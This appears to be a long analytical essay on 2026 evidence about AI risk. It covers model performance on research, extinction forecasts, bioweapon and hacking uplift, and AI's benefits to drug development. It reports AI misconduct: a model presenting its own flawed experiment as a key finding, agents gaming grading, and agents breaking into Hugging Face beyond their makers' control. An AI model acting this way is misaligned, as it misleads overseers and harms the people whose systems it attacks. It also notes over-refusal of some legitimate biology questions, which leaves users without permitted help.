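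Models do worse when success is hard to score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests them on its own staff's work and grades them by the standard it expects of an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two that top Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met that standard. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings.

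In an earlier round of the same tests, the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the marking criteria on average, and some of their mistakes were basic. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models, in which it allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, and a person who didn't check the set-up might have believed it.

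Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, found a similar weakness using a different method. They gave models the research literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals and compared them with what researchers in four fields published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions but fell far short on concrete approaches. The test is slightly unfair because it gives no credit for good ideas that no human had.

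AI is speeding up AI research but can't yet do all of it alone. A person still has to find the mistakes, which limits how fast the research can go. That limit is changing as AI improves, though. Epoch removed one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try.

Progress in AI capability is often easy to measure, while progress in safety is hard to measure. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for safety research, using 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for random guessing. If AI mainly speeds up research that is easy to check, its capabilities will pull further ahead of people's ability to control it.

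### Forecasts that answer different questions

Four prominent forecasts from 2026 seem to contradict one another. One, made by Hubinger in September, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The science writer Philip Ball recounts in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called that estimate "not unreasonable" on television. Hubinger was referring to future models, and *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) reported that he judged the models of the day to be low-risk.

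Also in September, Amodei wrote that a swarm like the one in July might be able to take over the entire internet in 6–12 months. In November, Christiano said in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading, which fairly describes what OpenAI's agents did in July.

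The much later dates come from a survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). In April and May, the institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions.

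These sources address different questions, so they can't be placed on one scale with Amodei as the most alarmed and the panel as the calmest. Hubinger's estimate is about everyone dying, while Christiano's is about AI taking power, which people might survive. Amodei describes what a swarm could do but gives no probability that one will do it. The panel's question isn't about danger, since an AI might outperform the best lawyers and accountants and still follow instructions, and one that is bad at tax law might still be very dangerous on a computer network.

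A median date of 2050 also leaves room for a sizeable chance that the milestone arrives much earlier. A forecaster could think that the panel's milestone has a 20% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. If this forecaster also thought that an AI arriving by 2036 had a 50% chance of killing everyone by then, they would put the risk of extinction by 2036 from that route at 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. They would agree with the median expert about the milestone and nearly agree with Hubinger about extinction.

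The institute put the same question to everyone on its panel, while Hubinger, Amodei and Christiano volunteered their views. People who aren't worried have less reason to speak up, so a collection of individual warnings will lean towards alarm. But the panel answered before the attack on Hugging Face and before the summer when Amodei says progress sped up, so some of its members might give an earlier date today.

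### The case that institutions will slow AI down

Some of the most careful sceptics accept much of the case for alarm. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, call it transformative and take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to design tests for it. But they reject the idea that a sufficiently intelligent AI would transform society by itself, whatever the obstacles. They call this idea technological determinism and point out that many AI chief executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics share it.

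They think the pace will depend on how fast people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, and patients won't see the full benefit until somebody reforms the trials. Narayanan and Kapoor made the longer case for this outlook in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they compared AI to electricity and the internet and objected to treating it as something like a separate species.

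For loss of control, the argument is that AI gains power only as fast as people hand it over, which they do slowly. Banks, armies and hospitals take years to change how they work, and that leaves time for failures to show up while they are still small.

Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that the usual evidence on self-improvement is as strong as people think, because most of it comes from tasks whose results are easy to verify. They see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended work. When they had frontier agents produce research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. They also regard alignment (making an AI's goals match its makers' intentions) as only one of many defences. The most neglected, in their view, is resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover, which could keep an AI's misbehaviour from becoming a catastrophe.

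Slow institutions give us much more reason to expect slow benefits than slow disasters. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without Hugging Face having adopted them. A hospital's purchasing department can delay a new diagnostic tool for years, but it can't delay an AI that breaks in. Slowness may even make disasters worse, because the same institutions have to repair their systems and write new rules.

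The argument is stronger about the scale of the harm. Richards and colleagues think an AI would need mines, factories and power plants to manage without people, and taking those over would be much slower than stealing a password. That is a good reason to doubt that July's agents were a few months away from ending the world.

Epoch's tests show the weakness on open-ended work just as clearly, and it is the best evidence against a runaway in the next few months. It is less reassuring about attacks on computer networks, which are among the easiest tasks to verify because the attacker either gets in or doesn't. An AI could therefore become dangerous at such attacks while it still writes papers that reviewers reject.

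*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a blunter reply to the 2025 essay, argues that the essay is still popular mainly because people want it to be true. That could be right, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is correct. Philip Ball's argument, from the other side of the debate, has the same problem.

### The case that the industry invented the story

Ball thinks arguing about percentages misses the point, because the AI industry chose the terms of the argument. He finds it odd that the panic of autumn 2026 started when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old junior researcher at Anthropic, resigned. Coxon's warnings weren't new, as Bostrom had made similar ones in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Yet journalists mostly assumed that the people who build AI know best, and hardly asked where their claims came from.

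According to Ball, technology companies have spent years promoting a myth of super-smart men who make things that ordinary people can't understand. The danger of AI is part of the myth, since it implies that only geniuses could make something so dangerous. The companies could also draw on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines, and on a habit of treating technical progress as a law of nature. Political and cultural debate is poorly equipped to challenge any of this. Ball suspects that the companies now believe the myth themselves.

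He has a point that knowing how to train a language model doesn't make anyone good at predicting the fate of civilisation, so working at Anthropic shouldn't give Hubinger's 10% estimate much extra weight. A company can also profit when the public believes its product is powerful enough to end the world.

But the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it's true. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers, which is hard to explain as marketing for Google. More importantly, the main findings about July come from investigators who read what the agents wrote and traced what they did, so they don't depend on trusting anyone's predictions. OpenAI had good reason to wish the attack hadn't happened, and Hugging Face had to deal with it regardless of how Silicon Valley sees itself. Ball gives good reasons to discount insiders' predictions, but those reasons apply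 much less to what their systems have already done.

The age of the warnings is also a weaker objection than he suggests. Even if they sound the same as they did in 2014, the evidence has changed since then, when Bostrom had no AI agents to observe.

### In what sense the threat is imminent

The evidence doesn't support calling existential risk from AI "imminent" if that means extinction or a permanent takeover is likely soon. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were far from capable of either, and people stopped the attack. A smaller disaster could well be close, such as a large and costly attack by AI agents that their makers can't quickly halt.

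It's harder to say whether the chance of an existential catastrophe in any given year is substantial. Hubinger's estimate implies roughly 1% a year, but that figure doesn't come from a measurement, and no measurement rules it out. The tests and incidents of 2026 can't rule out a figure ten times lower either.

The evidence best supports the remaining meaning of "imminent", that the last chance to prepare may be near even if the catastrophe isn't. Agents already break rules they understand, the companies running them have failed to contain them, and the capability they lack is growing fast. Nobody knows how long building controls that work on much stronger systems will take. METR's team needed three visits and about $400,000 worth of computing to work out what the July agents had done in less than a week, and those agents weren't strong enough to threaten humanity.

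## How close mass harm by people using AI is

In misuse, a person deliberately uses AI to hurt people, whereas nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Restrictions on public access address misuse most directly, because they aim to keep powerful models away from would-be attackers. Whether Premise 1 holds here depends on how near an existential catastrophe from misuse is, and most misuse could never cause one.

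### Which kinds of misuse could be existential

A gang that shuts down a hospital's computers may cause deaths, and a chemical attack on a crowded station could kill thousands, but humanity would recover from either. An attack threatens everyone only if it keeps spreading after the attacker has finished, or leaves the world in a state that nobody can reverse.

A pandemic keeps spreading because the pathogen copies itself. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes AI-enabled bioweapons as among the worst extinction scenarios researchers have raised. But the Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's people, and Europe recovered. To be existential, an engineered pandemic would have to be far worse than that, or damage society so badly that the survivors never rebuilt it. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be among the worst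 events in history without being existential.

A permanent dictatorship is the clearest example of an outcome nobody could reverse. A small group might use AI to seize a government and then watch everyone closely enough to prevent any revolt. But the people best placed to try this already run governments or AI companies, so limiting what the public can use would do little to stop them.

For biology, the main worry is that AI will increase the number of people who can make a weapon. Suppose that 1,000 people in the world are able to start a deadly pandemic, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. The yearly risk is

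1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000 ≈ 0.1%.

If AI raised the number of capable people to 100,000, and the newcomers were just as likely to do it, the yearly risk would be

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%.

These numbers are invented, and real newcomers would probably fail more often than experts. But the example illustrates how heavily the risk of mass harm depends on whether AI can make a novice capable, and researchers have tested this.

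### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. A randomly chosen 77 had the internet and the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet without AI.

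Each participant worked alone on five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was harmless. Nobody taught the participants to use the equipment or told them which materials to choose, and the people judging the results didn't know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks in the process, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

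The details are less reassuring. At 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, the share of people who reached the stage was higher in the AI group than in the internet group. In one task, growing human cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

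The trial couldn't narrow this down because so few people completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to do so. At the success rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing them.

### Where the novices went wrong

Some readers took the result as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only from practice and that no chatbot can put into words. Others thought the models of 2025 weren't good enough. A reanalysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), partly supports both explanations.

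They looked at a part of one core task that a person can do entirely on a computer, choosing the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the correct ones, but only 12 made the correct product, so most appeared to have failed at the lab work.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were correct. According to the participants' notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and four more used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left only 29 people who could have succeeded, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41%, compared with 21% based on the original figures.

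The transcripts showed that the models often gave incorrect advice. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poorly written questions much better. If all 60 people had started with the right pieces and method, and had succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have finished this task. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose well may also have been better at lab work. Those 25 would still have had to produce the virus, which was a separate task.

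Better advice could therefore remove part of the barrier, but only another trial could show how many more novices would get through.

### What a null result for old models can show

The trial is good evidence that the best models of summer 2025 didn't turn novices into competent virologists. Subject experts and superforecasters had greatly overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory. They predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the share that did. A new model's high score on a written virology test therefore isn't enough to conclude that beginners can now make viruses, because somebody still has to do the bench work.

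The trial can't show that current models are safe. Models have improved greatly since, in some cases on the same steps where they misled people, and users have had more practice with them. The trial also tested only novices. A trained biologist can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, so the same model may help an expert much more. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst case.

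In other ways the trial made the work easier than a real attack would be. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials to choose from, and they did each task separately. A terrorist would have to acquire the equipment and materials without alerting the police, then make every step work in sequence. So the 5% who completed the core tasks did not show that they could have run the whole process on their own, let alone produced a weapon.

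### Developers' own thresholds

Much of the public evidence on newer models comes from their developers, who measure each model against thresholds they set themselves. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 covers help with existing weapons, and CB-2 covers novel ones. For CB-2, Anthropic asks whether a model could replace the rare expertise that a well-funded team would need to design and use a novel weapon.

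Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 placed the model, with some uncertainty, at CB-1 but below CB-2. In November the company again judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that this kind of testing would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

CB-2 is closer to the existential danger, because people might have no immunity to a new pathogen and no vaccine against it. But a model below CB-2 isn't necessarily safe. Anthropic said the judgement about CB-2 was "much less clear" for Mythos 5, an earlier version, than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This is partly why Anthropic restricts biology questions on models that haven't reached CB-2, even though this means refusing some legitimate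 ones.

OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025, while the novices in Cambridge were still working. It began treating its ChatGPT agent as "High" risk in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Because a developer can apply such a rating before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous, the rating doesn't measure what attackers can do.

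Evidence about real attempts is sparse. Bettelheim and Owens report that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases since December 2025 in which people had used its models in ways that could support bioweapons development. Two involved research that makes dangerous viruses more harmful to study them. Anthropic acknowledged that intent is hard to determine. It called the cases "evidence not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude", but of research linked to "state actors of concern" who routinely get around its access controls.

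A critic of withholding can fairly quote that as support for Premise 1, particularly since it comes from a company that often warns about AI. It also means that a trial of undergraduates provides little evidence about the users Anthropic is worried about here, who already have laboratories and trained staff.

Bettelheim and Owens report that the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed over 100 national security specialists, and that 70% thought AI already makes it meaningfully more likely that someone will develop a bioweapon, or will do so within two to three years. They saw the main danger in lower barriers for less skilled attackers. "Meaningfully" is vague, though, and the 70% figure doesn't separate those who thought the risk had already risen from those who expected it to rise soon.

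### The UK test of AI hacking

AI's ability to break into computers is much easier to measure, and it has grown very quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from the institute's hardest hacking test so far, a simulated network belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, this one had no deliberately planted way in, and its defences were stronger. Each model was told to gain control of the company's research systems and had to work out how.

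*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs of the test and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. Both successful models ran experiments and built their own tools, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had not seen in its earlier tests. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a much easier AISI network, succeeding in only three of ten attempts.

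Zorz (2026) lists the test's limits in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows their capabilities but not what a member of the public could get them to do. The network was small, had no real users or cloud services, and ran without some standard Windows protections. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than intended.

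The most important limit may be that no person or AI was there to respond to an attack, although the network's machines had automated protection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports that the model scored 52% on challenges in evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, and failed to break into fully hardened targets. A company with an alert security team would probably do better than Zero Energy did, though these tests don't show how much better. Attackers could also improve on the institute's results by spending more or by having a skilled hacker guide the model.

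OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for cybersecurity. It gives this rating to models that can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a goal. The UK institute considers its results consistent with OpenAI's rating. Zero Energy resembles an attack from a goal alone, but its target was simulated.

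### Attacks on real organisations

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that the attackers combined software meant for testing an organisation's own defences with either illegally resold model access or cheap open models, which are months behind the most advanced models. Someone reportedly used one of these tools to break into the European Commission in October.

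The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than a typical human attacker's, but not cleverer. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The tools are also noisy, so defenders can easily detect them, at least until someone builds a stealthier one.

Three weeks earlier, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, had warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents, although experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of flaws AI was uncovering. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years. So AI misuse is already causing serious harm, and Premise 1 still holds only because it concerns existential threats.

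The criminals the NCSC describes exploited old, neglected weaknesses, using weaker tools than the models that solved Zero Energy. If criminals get tools as good as those models, patching known flaws will no longer be enough, and organisations with outdated systems may need years to replace them.

### How hacking could contribute to a catastrophe

Neither the UK test nor the autumn attacks by themselves put humanity's survival in doubt. A hacked company can recover by disconnecting its machines and restoring its files from backups. A wave of attacks on power stations and hospitals could kill many people, but it would leave survivors who could repair the damage.

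Cyberattacks could make another disaster worse. During a pandemic, an attack on hospitals or vaccine factories would cause deaths when care and vaccines were most needed. Decker raised the danger of an AI acting on its own to cause a false warning of a nuclear attack, but a person using an AI could just as well cause one. Hacking skill also brings loss of control closer, since an AI that can break into a hardened network without help has more of the abilities July's agents lacked.

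The evidence gives no reason to expect an existential biological attack soon, but it can't rule out a small yearly chance of one, and it is more informative about beginners than about experts. Vaccines and disease surveillance take years to prepare, so waiting for proof that a model can help make a new pathogen could leave too little time to build these defenses.

Hackers could shorten that time by stealing a frontier model. A thief who copied the parameters behind Fable and Mythos could run the model without Anthropic's filters or account checks. Anthropic thinks that even an earlier version without safeguards could help a well-resourced attacker.

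## What research and medicine gain from the most advanced models

Premise 3 of the case against withholding is that it would greatly set back research and medicine. In *AI is not yet driving drug development*, Primack and Rychlewski (2026) say AI's advocates made this argument during the safety debate of September 2026, warning that a slowdown would delay life-saving medicines. Primack and Rychlewski weren't convinced, because AI has so far done little to change which drugs reach patients. The medical results to date come mostly from AI that nobody proposes to withhold, and the largest promises depend on systems that don't exist yet.

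### Amodei's forecast

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, the best-known account of these gains, predicts that powerful AI would compress the next 50–100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5–10 years. By powerful AI he means a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which would design experiments, direct laboratory robots and invent new methods as well as analyse data. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* lists some of the expected results, including the prevention and treatment of nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and the elimination of most cancers. Most recognised human diseases have no approved therapy, according to Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*.

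Amodei argues that much of the progress in biology comes from a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, that give scientists a new way to measure or alter living things. The gene-editing tool CRISPR is one. He thinks a large supply of brilliant researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes. And many of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could work on lots of them at once. At ten times the usual rate, 5–10 years of work would produce 50–100 years of progress.

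He concedes that cells take days to grow, animal experiments take months, and human studies can take decades. Biological data are also noisy, and even clever researchers have to repeat some experiments. For these reasons he is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year. He also says that he used no rigorous method to compile his list of cures and that it will almost certainly prove wrong in its details.

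The argument from talent is plausible but has little support. The same few people may keep making the big discoveries partly because they get the best laboratories, and CRISPR was delayed partly by the lack of cheap DNA sequencing. If the main shortage were of tools and money, more geniuses would help less than he expects.

In his 2024 essay, Amodei counted the 5–10 years from the arrival of powerful AI. He wrote that on an aggressive timeline the cures might come 7–12 years after 2024, between 2031 and 2036. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, which gives the same dates. The forecast still depends on AI that can do nearly everything a biologist does, and no current model can. It is therefore a reason to worry about slowing development for a long time, but it is little evidence of what patients lose if a company withholds this year's model.

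### Mathematics and protein design

Shaywitz, a physician who has worked in the drug industry, writes in *AI in Drug R&D* (2026) that AI does best where there is plenty of relevant data, a precise goal, and fast, cheap, trustworthy feedback. These conditions become rarer as the work gets closer to patients.

Mathematics has the best feedback because a computer can check a proof line by line. Unreleased models have also achieved the most in mathematics, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's hundreds of other results. These are real gains for research, but they are still far from benefiting patients.

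In biology, the most famous success is AlphaFold, a specialised AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel prize. Amodei treats it as proof that AI can solve biological problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Shaywitz thinks it was an unusually easy case for AI, with two advantages that diseases of the human brain don't offer. Decades of laboratory work had already supplied the right answers for many proteins, and proteins fold similarly enough across species that data on one organism help with another.

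OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, reports that general-purpose models can design new proteins using reasoning and code. For each of five targets, laboratory tests found evidence that some of the designs would bind. A protein that binds to the right molecule in the body can be the starting point for a drug.

*OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives the detailed numbers. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of the proteins. Specialised models then supplied the sequences of chemical building blocks and chose which designs to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design tool, reported 19%, but the two figures come from separate experiments and are only roughly comparable.

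OpenAI had more success modifying antibodies that already worked, which is easier than inventing a binder from nothing. It redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new sequences (70%) still bound. For fragments of five antibodies that doctors use as treatments, the figure was 179 of 272 (66%).

On MotifBench, a computer test of designing a protein around a required feature, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model passed, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. The unreleased model may be considerably better at this task, but nobody has yet confirmed that in a laboratory. In an earlier project with the company Retro Biosciences, OpenAI warned that such computer tests are "often of limited value", because a higher score may not mean the proteins are more useful.

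*Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (Horsman, 2026) discusses an Anthropic experiment in which Claude produced working binders for 14 of 15 targets, with hit rates of about 22–35%. Claude ran RFdiffusion3 and other publicly available specialist tools, using a very long prompt that explained how to plan the work. The run used 12,500 hours of computing on H100 chips, and Horsman guesses that laboratory testing cost another $100,000 or more. Horsman thinks the advance is that people who aren't protein designers can now use these tools by asking in ordinary language.

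The specialist tools are improving too. Researchers at Biohub, a scientific research organisation, used one called ESMFold2 to design binders for five targets important in cancer and immunology. The computer search took days instead of months.

### AI-designed drugs in human trials

To work as a drug, a molecule that binds to its target must also reach the right tissue, stay there long enough, avoid affecting the rest of the body and make the patient better. Shaywitz notes that databases list more than a million molecules with known biological activity, but companies sell only a few thousand drugs.

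He co-wrote *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review led by the drug-discovery researcher Andreas Bender, which calls the evidence of clinical impact "disappointingly limited". As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hadn't fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. One earlier candidate had failed in Phase I, the first stage of human testing, and another in Phase II. Fortune (2026) reported that Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of the AlphaFold work, still had nothing in clinical trials in January 2026.

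Insilico Medicine's drug rentosertib has shown some promising results against idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually gets steadily worse. According to IntuitionLabs, a company that sells AI services to the drug industry, trial patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20.3 millilitres. However, the trial had only 71 patients in four groups and mainly tested safety. Insilico has registered a Phase III trial with 320 patients, which should give a much better idea of whether the drug works.

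Moderna and Merck have gone further with a personalised treatment for melanoma. AI selects which features of each patient's tumour a vaccine should target, and the patient also takes Keytruda, an existing cancer drug. The companies announced that their Phase III trial met its goals for keeping patients free of cancer. Primack and Rychlewski count this as one of the most notable late-stage uses of AI, but point out that the AI makes decisions about individual patients and isn't a general way to develop drugs faster.

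### A randomised trial in breast screening

AI has already helped patients in cancer screening. In Sweden's MASAI trial, one of the largest randomised trials in this area, researchers divided about 106,000 women into two groups. In one, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is normal practice. In the other, an AI tool first scored each scan for risk, and a second radiologist usually looked only at the high-risk scans.

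Screening with AI found 338 cancers, compared with 262 without it, and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The main endpoint was the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, often because the earlier screening missed them. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the group screened without AI. This met the trial's goal of showing that AI was no worse on this measure, but the difference was too small to show that it was better. The trial didn't test whether fewer women died.

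This is much stronger evidence of a medical benefit than any protein-design score. But it came from a specialised tool that reads mammograms, and withholding a new general model wouldn't stop anyone from using that tool.

### One drug from discovery to approval

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug owned by Takeda, is closer to approval than any other so-called AI drug. IntuitionLabs traces it to about 2016, when the companies Nimbus and Schrödinger used physics-based computer modelling to look for a molecule against a target that other researchers had already validated. Nimbus also used machine learning, but people disagree about whether this makes zasocitinib an AI-discovered drug. In June 2026 it beat an approved rival in a Phase III trial. IntuitionLabs expects an FDA decision in early 2027.

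That makes roughly eleven years, even though the developers didn't have to discover the target themselves. A typical candidate goes through the following steps. The figures for the three trial phases come from the FDA, as cited on AIAIAI.FYI.

| Step | Typical length | Share that moves on | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and animal tests | Several years | Varies widely | Knowledge of the disease, laboratory experiments |
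| Phase I: safety and dose in 20–100 people | Several months | About 70% | Permission to start, time for side effects to appear |
| Phase II: first real test of benefit, in up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | Recruitment, the course of the disease |
| Phase III: comparison in 300–3,000 patients | 1–4 years | About 25–30% | Recruitment at many hospitals, long follow-up |
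| Regulator's review | About 6–12 months | Most | Checking the evidence and the factory |

Multiplying the three pass rates gives

0.70 × 0.33 × 0.25 to 0.30 ≈ 6–7%.

Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, puts the overall success rate at about 10%. Teslo and the FDA differ most on Phase III, where Teslo's average success rate of 57.8% is about twice the FDA's. By either set of figures, around nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail.

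At the middle of the FDA's range, a company has to start about 16 candidates in Phase I to get one through Phase III. Using AI to design those candidates twice as fast wouldn't change that number, but using it to choose better candidates, so that half pass Phase II instead of a third, would reduce it to about 10. Shaywitz and colleagues modelled improvements at different stages and found that raising the success rate in trials, especially in Phase II, would help most. A lot of AI work, though, goes into earlier stages, where data are plentiful and the problems are easier to model.

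More drug candidates could lengthen the queue for Phase II trials. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares Phase II to a slow toll booth where a Ferrari waits as long as a Toyota. But discovery still matters. Fiona Marshall, the head of biomedical research at Novartis, suggested to Fortune that AI could eventually take five years off the average discovery timeline, though it couldn't bypass human safety trials. That would be a large improvement for a drug that would otherwise take 12 years.

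### What a better model can't easily speed up

A drug can do exactly what its designers wanted and still fail because they misunderstood the disease. Daphne Koller, the founder of the AI drug company insitro, says the industry has become good at making drugs but often aims them at the wrong targets. Shaywitz cites her finding that about a quarter of drug-target pairs in the 2024 pipeline involved just 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it. Developing another drug for one of those targets faster wouldn't do much for people with other diseases.

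Amodei's answer is that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. If AI designs much better drugs, researchers will need fewer patients to see that they help. He is right about the statistics. A standard rule for comparing two equal groups says that each group needs about

*n* = 16 / *d*²

patients, where *d* is the average benefit divided by the usual variation between patients (the standard deviation). This gives the trial roughly an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. A weak drug with *d* = 0.2 needs about 400 patients in each group. A strong one with *d* = 0.8 needs only 25.

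Recruiting 50 patients is quicker than recruiting 800. Amodei also points to the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which regulators approved in nine months. He thinks drugs that work very well could take about a year from start to finish. But COVID was spreading so quickly that thousands of volunteers were soon exposed to it, so researchers didn't have to wait long to see who fell ill. In a slow disease, researchers can't measure the benefit of even an excellent drug until untreated patients get worse.

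Teslo replies that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Osteoporosis, which weakens the bones of many older women, is the best example because researchers already have something close to what AI is expected to provide. Tests in rats predict unusually well which drugs will work in people, and 83.7% of Phase III trials for the disease succeed. Yet only two drug candidates remain in late-stage development.

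A company testing an osteoporosis drug has to show that it prevents fractures, which are rare. Phase III trials therefore enrol 10,000–16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Companies have mostly moved to other diseases. Better AI predictions might therefore lead to many more cancer drugs, because cancer trials can be short, but do little for slow diseases or ageing.

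AI can shorten some of the work around a clinical trial by helping to choose hospitals, match patients to studies, manage data and draft documents for the regulator. But people still have to volunteer and take the drug, and doctors then have to monitor their health. A company must also learn to manufacture the drug reliably in large quantities. AI may suggest a better process, but someone has to build the equipment and show that each batch is the same.

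### Marginal benefit

The loss from withholding a model is best measured by the model's marginal benefit rather than by the overall value of AI to medicine. Marginal benefit is what the model would add to what people can already do with existing models. If researchers would discover a drug in three years with the new model and in four with an existing one, the marginal benefit is discovering that drug a year sooner.

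| Result | What produced it | Loss if a company withholds its newest model |
|---|---|---|
| Better breast screening in Sweden | Specialised tool | None |
| Rentosertib, zasocitinib and the melanoma vaccine | Specialised tools | None |
| Claude's binders for 14 of 15 targets | General model running open specialised tools | Small, as long as existing models remain available |
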